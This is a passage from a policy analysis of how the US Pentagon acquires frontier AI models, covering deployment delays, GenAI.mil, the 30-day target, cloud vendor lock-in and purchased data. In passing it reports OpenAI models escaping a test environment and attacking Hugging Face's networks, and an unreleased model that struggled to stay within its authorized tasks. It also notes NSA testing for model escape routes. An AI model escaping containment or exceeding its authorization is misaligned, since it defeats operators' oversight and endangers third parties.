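Buchanan argues that funding a technology used to give the government an understanding of it and the power to shape its development. He told Klein that with AI, the government has neither "by default".

There is fairly strong evidence that governments lack knowledge about frontier AI that private firms hold. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of some of their largest models. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments increasingly lack data on how much AI computing power their own countries have. Dean Ball, who spent four months as a White House AI adviser under Trump, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that the job had not taught him much more about the inside of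 the leading AI companies than an outsider knows. He held the post only briefly, and intelligence agencies may know more, but his job was to advise the White House on AI.

Some of this ignorance comes from a staffing problem. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had probably hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to strengthen the government's work on AI. He and Collins write that by late 2025, many of the government's AI experts had left or lost their jobs. An administration could rebuild that staff without paying for any AI models.

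Private funding also means that the government's security rules do not automatically apply. Buchanan told Klein that people at San Francisco house parties discuss their companies' techniques, which can be very valuable to competitors. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model's weights would get the trained model without paying to train it. Government control does not guarantee secrecy, since spies worked on the atomic bomb project, but it let officials decide how much protection to demand.

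Buchanan's argument is weaker on control, as a policy he was among the early advocates of shows. In 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China, even though the government had not paid to develop them. It could do this because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, using equipment from the United States and a few allies. Early funding did not guarantee lasting control either, since the Pentagon funded the chip industry early on and still lost its influence over it.

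However, a government's power to block sales does not let it direct what firms make. Export controls can keep a chip out of China, but they do not let a defence agency decide what the next AI model will be good at.

### Why a specification does not fit a general-purpose model

Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's former head of purchasing, told the House hearing that the department often buys software the way it buys major hardware. Officials set rigid requirements, run a long competition and then, years later, fund costly contracts to adapt software that is often obsolete on delivery. This is a bad way to buy most software, but it can work if the buyer knows what it needs and the supplier knows how to make it.

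A company first trains a frontier model on an enormous range of material, without a list of military tasks in mind, and only then tests it to find out what it can do. Scaling laws help predict how accurately the model will guess the next piece of text, but not whether it will be able to find a flaw in a program or plan a supply route. Customers discover further uses after the release. DARPA took this approach with its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to see how well AI could find and repair weaknesses in software.

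An official writing a specification therefore has to guess what models will be able to do. If they specify an ability that no model has yet, the company cannot honestly promise it. If they specify only what last year's model could do, the agency may pay for less than the public already gets. Murray told the hearing in March 2024 that nobody could predict how AI would progress beyond the next few years, and predicting even that far ahead now looks optimistic.

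Perry's preferred alternative, the performance specification, is a better fit because it leaves the method to the manufacturer, but the buyer still has to decide in advance what to test. That is practical for a radio but less so for an AI model. An office might use the same model to summarise reports and write code, and a good result on the first task is little assurance about the second.

Detailed requirements are even less useful when companies replace their models so quickly. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, or about one every three weeks. Not all of them replaced earlier models, but an agency that spent a year on a specification would probably end up describing a model that the company no longer considered its best. The agency could pay for a special military version, but it would then have to pay again for each new model or keep the old one. Buyers of hardened space processors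 faced the same choice, though the commercial processors theirs were based on took years to become outdated.

Murray's study, *Software Is Never Done*, urged the Pentagon to pay for software as something that needs constant improvement, rather than as a product with a delivery date. Murray described the study as in many ways a rephrasing of a 1987 report, which had itself counted more than 30 earlier studies of the subject. Daniel Patt, who testified beside Murray, compared a program's source code to wet clay, which engineers can easily reshape until they turn it into a finished program. They therefore need to hear from users and try again. Engineers who build AI models need this feedback at least as much, because they usually cannot correct a weakness by editing a line of code. They have to train the model further and then check that they have not made it worse at something else.

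An agency can still write a specification for a narrow program, such as one that finds vehicles in drone video, because it can define success and test for it. With a frontier model, it can specify where the computers are located, who may see the data and how soon the supplier must deliver updates, and it can test each new version on its own work before letting staff use it. But it has to choose the model from those that companies have already built for other customers.

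## How long the delay was, and how short it has become

A defence agency may get a product the day a company releases it or many years later. Some of the delay is building time, when the supplier adapts the product or sets up separate machines to run it. Approval time is how long officials then take to authorize it. Replacement time is how long the agency keeps using an old version after a newer one is available to it.

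These stages can overlap, and few records separate them, but it matters which takes longest. Faster approval does little for an agency waiting for a redesigned chip, and nothing for one that already has permission to upgrade but has not done so.

### Chips and office software

Building was usually the slowest stage for military chips. In 1986 the Packard Commission blamed military specifications for putting them three to five years behind commercial chips. Hardened chips also needed a new circuit design. BAE was selling the hardened RAD750 by 2002, five years after the release of the desktop chip it copied. Slow replacement then added much more delay. BAE still offered the RAD750 in 2025, when the original design was 28 years old, and a satellite that carries one has to keep it for as long as the satellite operates.

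The performance lost to such a delay depends on how fast the commercial product is improving. If performance doubles every two years, a chip that is *d* years behind is slower by a factor of 2^(*d*/2). A three-year delay gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and a five-year delay gives 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Commercial processors improved at roughly this pace in the 1980s and 1990s. How much a slower chip matters depends on its use. A missile's guidance computer has to finish its calculations in time, and any speed beyond that is of little use. Code-breakers lose much more because they can always use more computing power.

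Office software needs very little development for classified facilities, because they use the same Word program as everyone else. Porchia and Finkenstadt estimate that approval may take 6 to 18 months. Replacing the software can take far longer than either step.

In one well-documented case, some US Navy staff were still using Windows XP more than eight years after Microsoft had replaced it. Microsoft put XP on sale in October 2001, released its successor to the public in January 2007, and stopped issuing routine security fixes for XP in April 2014. The Navy began to move off XP in 2013, but in June 2015 it still had about 100,000 workstations running XP or other old Microsoft products. That month it agreed to pay Microsoft $9.1 million to keep supplying fixes for them, the IDG News Service reported at the time. Slow approval can explain only a small part of the Navy's delay in replacing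 XP.

The Navy kept using old Windows products because, a spokesman said, it relied on older programs that needed them. It could not upgrade the computers until those programs were rewritten or replaced, and meanwhile it had to pay for fixes that customers with newer versions got free.

### Floppy disks in the nuclear forces

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to American nuclear forces, is a clearer case of choosing to keep old technology. In *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), the Government Accountability Office reported that the system ran on an IBM Series/1, a 1970s computer, and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. A Pentagon spokeswoman said it remained in use because it still worked.

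The Air Force replaced the floppy disks with modern storage in June 2019 but kept the rest of the system, according to the trade publication C4ISRNET. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained it, said that nobody could hack something without an internet address, and that the system "is old and it is very good".

The Air Force could also keep a new computer off the internet, which weakens Rossi's argument about hacking. A better reason to leave such a system alone is that its operators know its faults after decades of use. A replacement would have new ones, and an error in a message to a nuclear force could be catastrophic. But as a system ages, spare parts become scarce and few people know how to make repairs. The auditors had found that the Pentagon planned to replace the disks by the end of 2017, so even an agency content with an old system may keep parts of it longer than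 it intends.

### The first models on classified networks

The first AI model in a top secret cloud took a long time to set up and approve. Microsoft spent 18 months preparing an isolated cloud for a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Manson's *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024). The work included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the executive in charge, said the team was not sure how to do it when they started in 2022.

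GPT-4 went live in the isolated cloud on 2 May 2024, about thirteen and a half months after its public release. The delay was shorter than the building time because Microsoft had started work before that release. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service. Microsoft (2025) announced the agencies' authorization on 16 January 2025, eight and a half months after the launch. By then GPT-4 had been public for 22 months. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-4o, eleven days after GPT-4 went live in the isolated cloud.

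The next models reached the classified clouds faster, probably because Microsoft had already built the cloud and obtained approval for the service that runs them. Microsoft (2025) offered GPT-5.2 to businesses on 11 December 2025. It made the model available in its secret and top secret clouds 35 days later, according to *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (Microsoft, 2026).

Anthropic also reached classified networks early. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes it as the first frontier AI company to deploy models there and dates its support for the military to June 2024. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's date in May. Both can be right if Anthropic counts only companies that deploy their own models. OpenAI had developed GPT-4, but Microsoft installed it, and the intelligence agencies had not yet accredited it.

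The table gives the earliest dates on record for several models and ChatGPT as a product. A dash means no supplier or agency has announced a clear date.

| Model or product | Commercial release | Available for unclassified defence work | Available for classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | 2 May 2024; authorized 16 January 2025 |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | – | June 2024 |
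| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 12 August 2024 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – | 15 January 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 2026 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 | – |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 31 August 2026, on GenAI.mil | By September 2026, in Maven |

Most of these dates come from suppliers' announcements, and people may not start using a model until later. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Scientific American reported that tools from OpenAI, Google and xAI were not yet running inside the military's classified networks. Yet Microsoft had put GPT-5.2 in its classified clouds in January. Most likely, either agencies had not started using the model or its users were outside the military.

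The delay can vary widely with the service an agency uses, as it did for GPT-5.6. OpenAI offered the model to federal customers through ChatGPT Enterprise one day after the public release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026), but the Department of Health and Human Services got it only in late July. It reached Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for American agencies, 62 days after the public release, going by the date of Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

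The one-day route does not suit most military work because ChatGPT Enterprise had FedRAMP's Moderate approval, which is enough for many civilian agencies but does not meet the Pentagon's Level 5. The table gives the date for Azure Government instead, since it is a safer guide to what a defence user could have had.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened its AI site, GenAI.mil, on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the only commercial model. The site launched 54 days after the order to build it, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That is very fast for the Pentagon, but the order came almost three years after ChatGPT's public release. For most of those three years, nobody had told the department to build such a site for everyone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's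 technology chief, acknowledged that staff already used AI at home and that "it just wasn't available at work", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

Adding a second supplier took much longer than opening the site. OpenAI announced its plan to join the site on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In mid-June it expected to be ready in early July, as Konkel and Kelley reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT Mil arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks after the forecast date. Grok joined the same day but took even longer, since the Pentagon had signed an agreement for it around December.

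Tucker quotes a former defence official who took part in such tests and called the preparation "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it to do. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways into it and ways the model might get out.

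That last check is reasonable, because in the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI models, including the most advanced GPT-5.6, got out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agency therefore has a good reason to spend some time on testing, even if 203 days seems too long. Building and testing overlapped, so it is impossible to say how much of that time was approval.

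The Department of War did not name the model behind ChatGPT Mil in the press release, so no one can calculate how old that model was either. The department said that the service would start with chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, with other features "sequenced over time".

### The 30-day target

In the old system, a programme manager could be years behind industry without missing any deadline. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline for AI in a strategy memorandum to the department's senior leaders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He told the department's AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models could be in use "within 30 days of public release". Buyers were to make this a primary criterion when choosing models.

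The memorandum also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive rules not required by law. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model might not behave as its makers or users intend.

The record since then is mixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash met the target easily, if the account of its same-day release is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro took eight weeks to reach GenAI.mil, and GPT-5.6 took about twice the permitted time to reach Azure Government. GPT-5.2 took 35 days to reach the classified clouds, but OpenAI had released it before Hegseth set the target. Four models are too few for an average. Even the delays that missed the target were short compared with the 22 months it took to get GPT-4 authorized in a top secret cloud.

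The memorandum is unclear about which networks a model must reach within 30 days. Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to offer leading models "at all classification levels", but the sentence setting the 30-day target does not mention classification. A model that reached the unclassified site in four weeks and the top secret network a year later might therefore meet the target.

Suppliers also had to change how they sold their products. Only a year earlier, according to the CNAS essay, many had planned to charge the government extra for new versions, if they planned to provide them at all. An agency buying on those terms can stay on an old version because nobody has budgeted for the next one. Making speed a condition of purchase should help, provided that buyers turn down slow suppliers.

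### What a few months now cost

A delay that would be trivial for a spacecraft processor can be serious for an AI model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all its games, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

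An agency eight months behind in November would have missed the whole rise. Under the doubling rule for chips, the same delay leaves a user with a processor only about 1.3 times slower.

This comparison exaggerates the loss in everyday work. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 chose problems that models of the time could not solve, so scores had a lot of room to rise. A clerk who used AI to summarise supply orders would probably have noticed less change over the same months. But an analyst who needed a model to solve an unfamiliar problem without guidance might have had one that failed nearly every time, while a member of the public had one that usually succeeded.

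The faster software improves, the more effort an agency should put into upgrading it. The administrator who carries updates into a classified building could once skip several versions of Word without anyone minding, but skipping several frontier models could now mean missing abilities that did not exist when the agency installed its last one.

### Has commercial parity arrived?

Commercial parity means that defence users get the same product, with the same functions, at the same time as commercial customers. Joshua Marcuse argues in the CNAS essay that this is now attainable and that buyers will soon expect it. Marcuse used to run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, so he knows both sides of the business, but he is now Google Public Sector's director of defence strategy and is praising his employer's product.

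His main evidence is that Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Pentagon on 19 May 2026. No independent account seems to confirm this, though Google would be taking a risk by inventing a date that thousands of users could check. The release was an important achievement because it shows that a company can prepare a defence version before the public launch. But Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most capable model when it was released, had reached GenAI.mil "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", according to Karen Dahut, the head of Google Public Sector. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that defence staff had been using a preview for several weeks, so some had waited less.

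Dahut attributes Google's speed to how it separates government data. Google uses software to keep the data apart within its commercial cloud, while competitors often run physically separate data centres for government. This would reduce building time, because Google does not have to install each model on a second set of machines. This approach does not help with secret work, which Michael says the Pentagon has to do in an isolated cloud that nobody else can use. Marcuse thinks the department should move away from government-only data centres, a change that would favour Google.

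Marcuse also cites 1.7 million active users, but in May the War Department wrote only that 1.3 million people "have used" the site, a total that includes anyone who tried it once. It also reported tens of millions of prompts in five months. If that means 20 million to 99 million, the average user entered 15 to 76 prompts, or roughly one to four a week. People who used it nearly every day would account for most of these, so many of the others must have barely used it.

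In June, Michael went further than Marcuse, saying that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. This is hard to believe, since three months later Mazol put the number of near-daily users at about half a million. The total number of users also seems to have stopped growing quickly. CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, reported 1.6 million in late June, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported 1.7 million in early July, a figure officials were still using in September.

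The starting point is uncertain too. Michael compared the new total with 80,000 AI users in December. But *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, an association for special operations troops, says about 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, an earlier in-house system for unclassified work. The 80,000 may have been current users and the 700,000 everyone who had ever logged in. If so, Michael compared a cumulative total with a count of current users, which makes the growth look larger than it was.

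One defence official thought that NIPRGPT could do more than the first tools on GenAI.mil. The department shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. The Army had already blocked NIPRGPT over concerns about cybersecurity and data handling, so its additional functions may have made it riskier to use.

GenAI.mil's popularity is poor evidence that it matches what commercial customers have, because many of its users had no other AI tool at work. Michael said that AI could help finish a report to Congress in five hours when it might otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. According to examples that the department gave Nextgov/FCW, a member of the Navy Recruiting Command's staff used Gemini to build a personnel database in three months, a job that would otherwise have taken several years. These savings are large, but they are measured against working without AI, not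 against using the tools available to commercial customers.

One official who paid for Claude at home could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The official attributed the difference to limits in GenAI.mil: it had no API (a connection that lets other programs send requests to a model), it could not work inside the official's email, and it did not let the official build agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

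This is one anonymous official's estimate, and it combines the effects of several differences. Claude is not on GenAI.mil, and the home computer may have been better. The work may also have suited AI unusually well. The complaint about agents is puzzling, because by April users had built more than 100,000 of them with a Google tool on the site. The official may have lacked access to the tool, or may have meant agents that can act in other programs, which are much more useful than agents confined to one website.

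But the missing functions are easier to check than the twelvefold difference, and they fit the Pentagon's announcements. ChatGPT Mil started with only its core features. A defence official told Tucker that engineers had built it "to be separate from the commercial model". In June, Michael described the work as catching up with "what's basic in the commercial world".

The delay in getting a new model is now short, and at least once it seems to have disappeared, but the gap in what people can do with the model is still wide. A company can put new weights on an approved system in a day. Connecting the model to email, files and other programs raises new security questions, because a model with more access can do more damage if it makes a mistake or an attacker tricks it. Each connection may need its own approval. Marcuse concedes that parity is "not evenly distributed, yet", which is fair for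 models but understates how far everything around them lags.

Agencies do not always want a product identical to the commercial one. Anthropic made Claude Gov models for national security customers, and these were already in classified use when The Washington Times (2025) reported on them that June. The company had trained them to refuse fewer requests involving classified material. An analyst working with secret reports would probably have found the standard Claude less helpful, even if it had been newer.

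### Models that companies have not released

The 30-day target and most claims about parity measure the delay from the day a model goes on sale. By then the company's own staff may have been using it for months, and may already have a better model.

In October 2026 an internal Claude model found a faster way to solve the logic problem 3-SAT than most experts had thought possible. Anthropic reported this in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), but customers could not buy the model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month but shelved it after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

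In the 1950s, businesses waited for commercial versions of the government's computers. That order has since reversed, and a defence agency can now be as up to date as every other customer and still be behind the supplier.

The gap may matter less than it seems. Some unreleased models are unfinished or too expensive to offer to many people, and GPT-6.1 reportedly had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. A defence agency would not necessarily be better off with such a model, but it has an interest in knowing what the model can do, since a rival's laboratory may soon build one as capable.

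Companies sometimes give officials an early look at a model. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June 2026, about two weeks before the public release, and said that the preparations included "engagement with the U.S. government". Those officials may have learned about the model before the public did, but a preview for testing does not give analysts a tool they can use in their work.

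The supplier still decides when the 30 days begin. If a company uses a model internally for six months and then delivers it to the Pentagon 30 days after its public release, it has met the target, even though the Pentagon gets the model seven months after the company's own engineers.

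## Dependence on companies' computing power and data

The Pentagon now gets some AI models soon after everyone else, but it runs them largely on machines that companies own, and often inside software that companies own too. Whether this matters depends on what would happen if a supplier raised its price, changed its product or walked away. An agency can find out by asking four questions about anything it buys:

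1. Is there a substitute that could do the same job on the same network?
2. How long would a switch take, and what would it cost?
3. Can the supplier stop the service, or change it, without the agency's consent?
4. Can the agency inspect the product well enough to know what it does and whether it works?

Buying office chairs is ordinary purchasing, because an agency can easily switch suppliers and would lose no important function in the meantime. An agency is locked in when a supplier's product is hard to replace. For example, replacing an old payroll program that runs on the agency's own computers under a permanent licence might take three years, but staff would still get paid if the supplier went bankrupt tomorrow. Dependence is more serious, because the agency would lose an important function before it could arrange a replacement. Renting cloud computing makes this more likely, since the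 service ends when the supplier stops running it.

### From one cloud supplier to several

The CIA took the first big step in early 2013, when it chose Amazon Web Services to build and run a cloud for secret work. IBM complained that the agency had not evaluated its bid properly, and the Government Accountability Office partly agreed (Greene, 2013, *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract*). Amazon went to court to keep the contract and won that October. Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) reported that the cloud was due to open to all 17 intelligence agencies the following summer, and that they would pay only for what they used. An agency with a burst of work could therefore rent more machines for a week.

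The Pentagon also planned to give its main cloud contract, JEDI, to one company. *Lawmakers to Trump* (Superville and O'Brien, 2019) reported that Amazon and Microsoft were the finalists in 2019. Microsoft won, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. By then the CIA had moved to several suppliers for its next cloud contract. *CIA's Next Cloud Contract May Be Worth $10B* (Levinson) described that contract before the award, and *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* (Bloomberg Government) listed Google among the winners. The Pentagon followed in December 2022 with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC).

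| Year | Contract | Suppliers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | CIA, Commercial Cloud Services | Amazon | $600 million |
| 2019 | Pentagon, JEDI (cancelled in 2021) | Microsoft | Up to $10 billion over ten years |
| 2020 | CIA, Commercial Cloud Enterprise | Several, including Google | "Tens of billions", by the CIA's estimate |
| 2022 | Pentagon, JWCC | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Up to $9 billion |

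The joint contract covers unclassified, secret and top secret work, and lets the Pentagon deal directly with the cloud companies instead of through resellers, according to *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022). *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* (Perez) puts orders at more than $3.9 billion by the end of fiscal year 2025. The Defense Information Systems Agency still runs ten data centres and its own cloud, called Stratus, so the Pentagon has not handed over everything. The agency also wants more suppliers. A notice on the contracting site FedOps describes a successor with separate contracts for the largest cloud companies, for other online services, and for small and innovative firms. *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the agency was preparing to invite bids in August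 2026.

A contract with four suppliers gives a programme a real choice when it starts, but the choice may later become mostly nominal. In 2026 the Missile Defense Agency used the joint contract to order two and a half years of cloud services from Amazon for $398 million, and Amazon was the only bidder, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). The other three suppliers may have had ordinary reasons not to bid, but a single bid for an order of that size is weak competition.

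In November 2025 Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that there was "little ability" to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs. They blamed slow purchasing and, above all, a lack of computing infrastructure, and so wanted closer partnerships with AI companies. AI has also raised the sums involved again. That same month Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for American government customers. The plan adds almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the electricity use of a million homes, across Amazon's top secret, secret and unclassified government clouds.

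The planned investment is more than five times the ceiling of the Pentagon's joint cloud contract, and no agency had to ask Congress for it. Amazon is presumably counting on agencies to rent what it builds. Konkel (2026) reports in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* that Amazon has also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. Credits cut an agency's bill for a while, but they encourage its engineers to build on Amazon's tools, which makes it harder to switch providers once the credits run out.

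CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, plans to run its cloud in secure data centres with the contractor Leidos, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon and NVIDIA plan federal facilities with 100,000 AI chips, according to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026). Agencies may soon have more places to run a model, though most will probably use NVIDIA's chips.

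### The Navy cloud that could not leave Microsoft

In 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, wanted to give Microsoft a three-year cloud contract without competition, and the law required it to explain why. Its explanation, *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*, is an unusually frank description of lock-in.

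Fifteen Navy programmes used this cloud to track which ships were ready for sea, analyse weapons tests and run war games. In April 2025 NAVSEA asked all four companies on the joint contract whether they could take it over. Amazon, Google and Oracle had substitutes for most of its parts, but replied that they could not support the whole system as it stood, or could not do so in time. Their clouds had tools for moving data between classification levels, but NAVSEA had verified only Microsoft's for the types and amounts of data involved.

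NAVSEA estimated that moving the system from Microsoft's cloud to another would take at least 36 months, but redacted the cost. The engineers had built the system with Microsoft's own database, encryption-key store and monitoring tools, so they would have had to rebuild it "from the ground up" while paying to keep the old one running. They would also have needed new security approvals, because the existing ones relied on safeguards that Microsoft's cloud supplied. The approval process therefore not only delays new software but also makes an existing supplier harder to replace.

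The document does not cover the supplier's power to stop or change the service. The contract ran for one year with two optional years, and such options normally belong to the government, so Microsoft could not leave whenever it liked. But a cloud company decides when to retire an old version of a tool, and its customers have to adapt.

The Navy's cyber defence staff had sensors on the system it was renting and could watch for attacks, but they could not see everything Microsoft did to maintain its cloud. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the commands for them, often without the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. John Sherman, who had announced the joint cloud contract when he was the Pentagon's chief information officer, told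 ProPublica that he probably should have known about the practice. Microsoft ended it within days of the report.

NAVSEA's account is somewhat suspect, because officials who want to avoid a competition have to show that only one company can do the job. The replies from its rivals are better evidence, because Amazon, Google and Oracle said no despite having a strong incentive to accept a new customer.

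The original contract was open to competition, at least among small businesses. G2OPs won it in 2021 and supplied the Microsoft services, according to Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025). The lock-in came later, from many engineering decisions that probably each looked sensible. It affects one system rather than the whole Navy, since the Department of the Navy has placed cloud orders with all four companies.

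NAVSEA plans to make later moves easier with open containers, which package a program with the software it needs so that it can run on different clouds. This should help, but a program in a container may still rely on a Microsoft database outside it.

### Should the Pentagon give up its separate data centres?

Joshua Marcuse, the Google executive who wrote the CNAS essay, thinks the Pentagon should rely on commercial infrastructure even more. His argument has five premises:

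1. Defence agencies will want far more AI computing than government-only data centres can supply.
2. Electricity, chips and data centres are scarce, so separate government facilities take them from the rest of the economy.
3. A lead in AI models is short-lived, and the lasting contest is over infrastructure.
4. Commercial data centres are much harder to knock out than a few easily targeted government ones.
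5. Engineers can find secure ways to use commercial machines for defence work.

Marcuse concludes that the department should move away from the separate government clouds it has used since 2011, when Amazon opened its first one.

Marcuse gives no figures for the first premise, although the Pentagon's AI chief has said that the department lacks the computing capacity to use AI in everything. Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts is the kind of separate capacity that Marcuse expects to fall short, and it may or may not be enough. The second premise is partly right. A chip does the same work wherever it is, but a machine reserved for one customer sits idle when that customer has nothing to run, while a shared machine can serve somebody else.

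The fourth premise is plausible for missiles but less plausible for software faults, which can affect many sites at once. In October 2025, an error in one Amazon cloud region disrupted websites and apps around the world.

The essay's argument is weakest on security, because it calls for the Pentagon to "pioneer" secure methods without describing one. Designers of secure operating systems spent decades trying to keep secret and unclassified work apart on shared machines, but agencies mostly went back to separate machines. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that let one program read data belonging to another. Cloud companies responded quickly, and the remaining risk may be acceptable for sensitive but unclassified work. The Pentagon's technology chief still insists on an isolated cloud for secret work.

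Another objection is that leaving "government-only" clouds would weaken the Pentagon's bargaining power. If Marcuse is right that the lasting advantage lies in infrastructure, the Pentagon should be careful about whose infrastructure it relies on. But companies already own most of these clouds, so the Pentagon would mainly lose capacity that nobody else can use, not public property. In a shortage, it would then have to compete with other customers, although the Defense Production Act lets it put some of its orders first.

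Marcuse wants agencies to use several clouds, which would preserve some of their bargaining power. NAVSEA's experience suggests that they would have to design their systems for this from the start. Marcuse's employer would benefit from the change, but he may still be right about wasted chips.

### The data that agencies buy

Agencies have long collected their own intelligence, and American law has also let them order platforms to hand over foreigners' messages. They can now also buy data from brokers, who collect records from phone apps, advertisers and public files and sell them to almost anyone who pays. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it bought phone location data that included Americans, and that it did not think it needed a warrant to do so. A 2018 Supreme Court ruling usually requires a warrant to get such records from a phone company, but the agency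 did not think the ruling applied to purchases. Its staff had received permission to search the American data five times in two and a half years.

A panel of advisers examined agencies' purchases of data for the Director of National Intelligence in January 2022, and the government declassified its report in June 2023. The panel found that the data had clear intelligence value and that agencies were buying a lot of it, but had no complete record of their purchases. It also found that the data could reveal sensitive facts about nearly everyone, even when sellers had removed the names, and that someone could misuse it for blackmail or harassment. The panel recommended a catalogue, common standards, and stricter protection for the most sensitive data. In May 2024 the director's office issued a policy along these lines.

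Buying data from brokers is a serious privacy problem but usually creates only mild dependence, because many brokers sell similar data and an agency can change suppliers quickly. However, the agency often cannot trace a record to its origin or check its accuracy. A company further up the chain can also cut the supply, as Apple did in 2021 when it made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps.

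An ally can be in a much worse position. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to a system that supplied it with commercial satellite images, including those of the American company Maxar. Maxar was willing to serve Ukraine, but the US government controlled the accounts. Ukraine was at war and could not quickly find an equal source.

### Who owns what an agency puts in

When an agency loads its own records into a company's software, the records remain government property, but the way they are arranged may not. Engineers have to specify in the software that an entry in one database and a radar track in another refer to the same ship, and what a user may do with that ship. Over several years, this arrangement can become more valuable than the records. Marcuse, too, warns against storing it in formats that only one supplier's software can read.

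In 2017, the New York Police Department was replacing its Palantir software. BuzzFeed News reported that the two sides disagreed over whether Palantir had to supply the results of years of analysis in a form that a new system could use. The department still owned its files, but that did not settle the dispute.

The Pentagon's rights in software depend on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all of a custom program, it may use, change and share the code freely. If it split the cost with the company, then for the first five years it may usually share the code only for government work. If the company paid for everything, the government's rights are narrow, and with a commercial product it generally gets the same licence as other customers. Perry's reforms of the 1990s steered the Pentagon towards commercial products, and therefore towards the weakest of these rights.

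Records of use could also help a supplier improve its product, because they show where analysts corrected wrong labels or rewrote bad answers. Google and OpenAI have promised not to train their public models on what staff enter into GenAI.mil, but a supplier's engineers can still learn which functions fail and what officers ask for. Hardly any outsiders can see this information on a classified network, so the existing supplier can improve its product using knowledge that its rivals lack.

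### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

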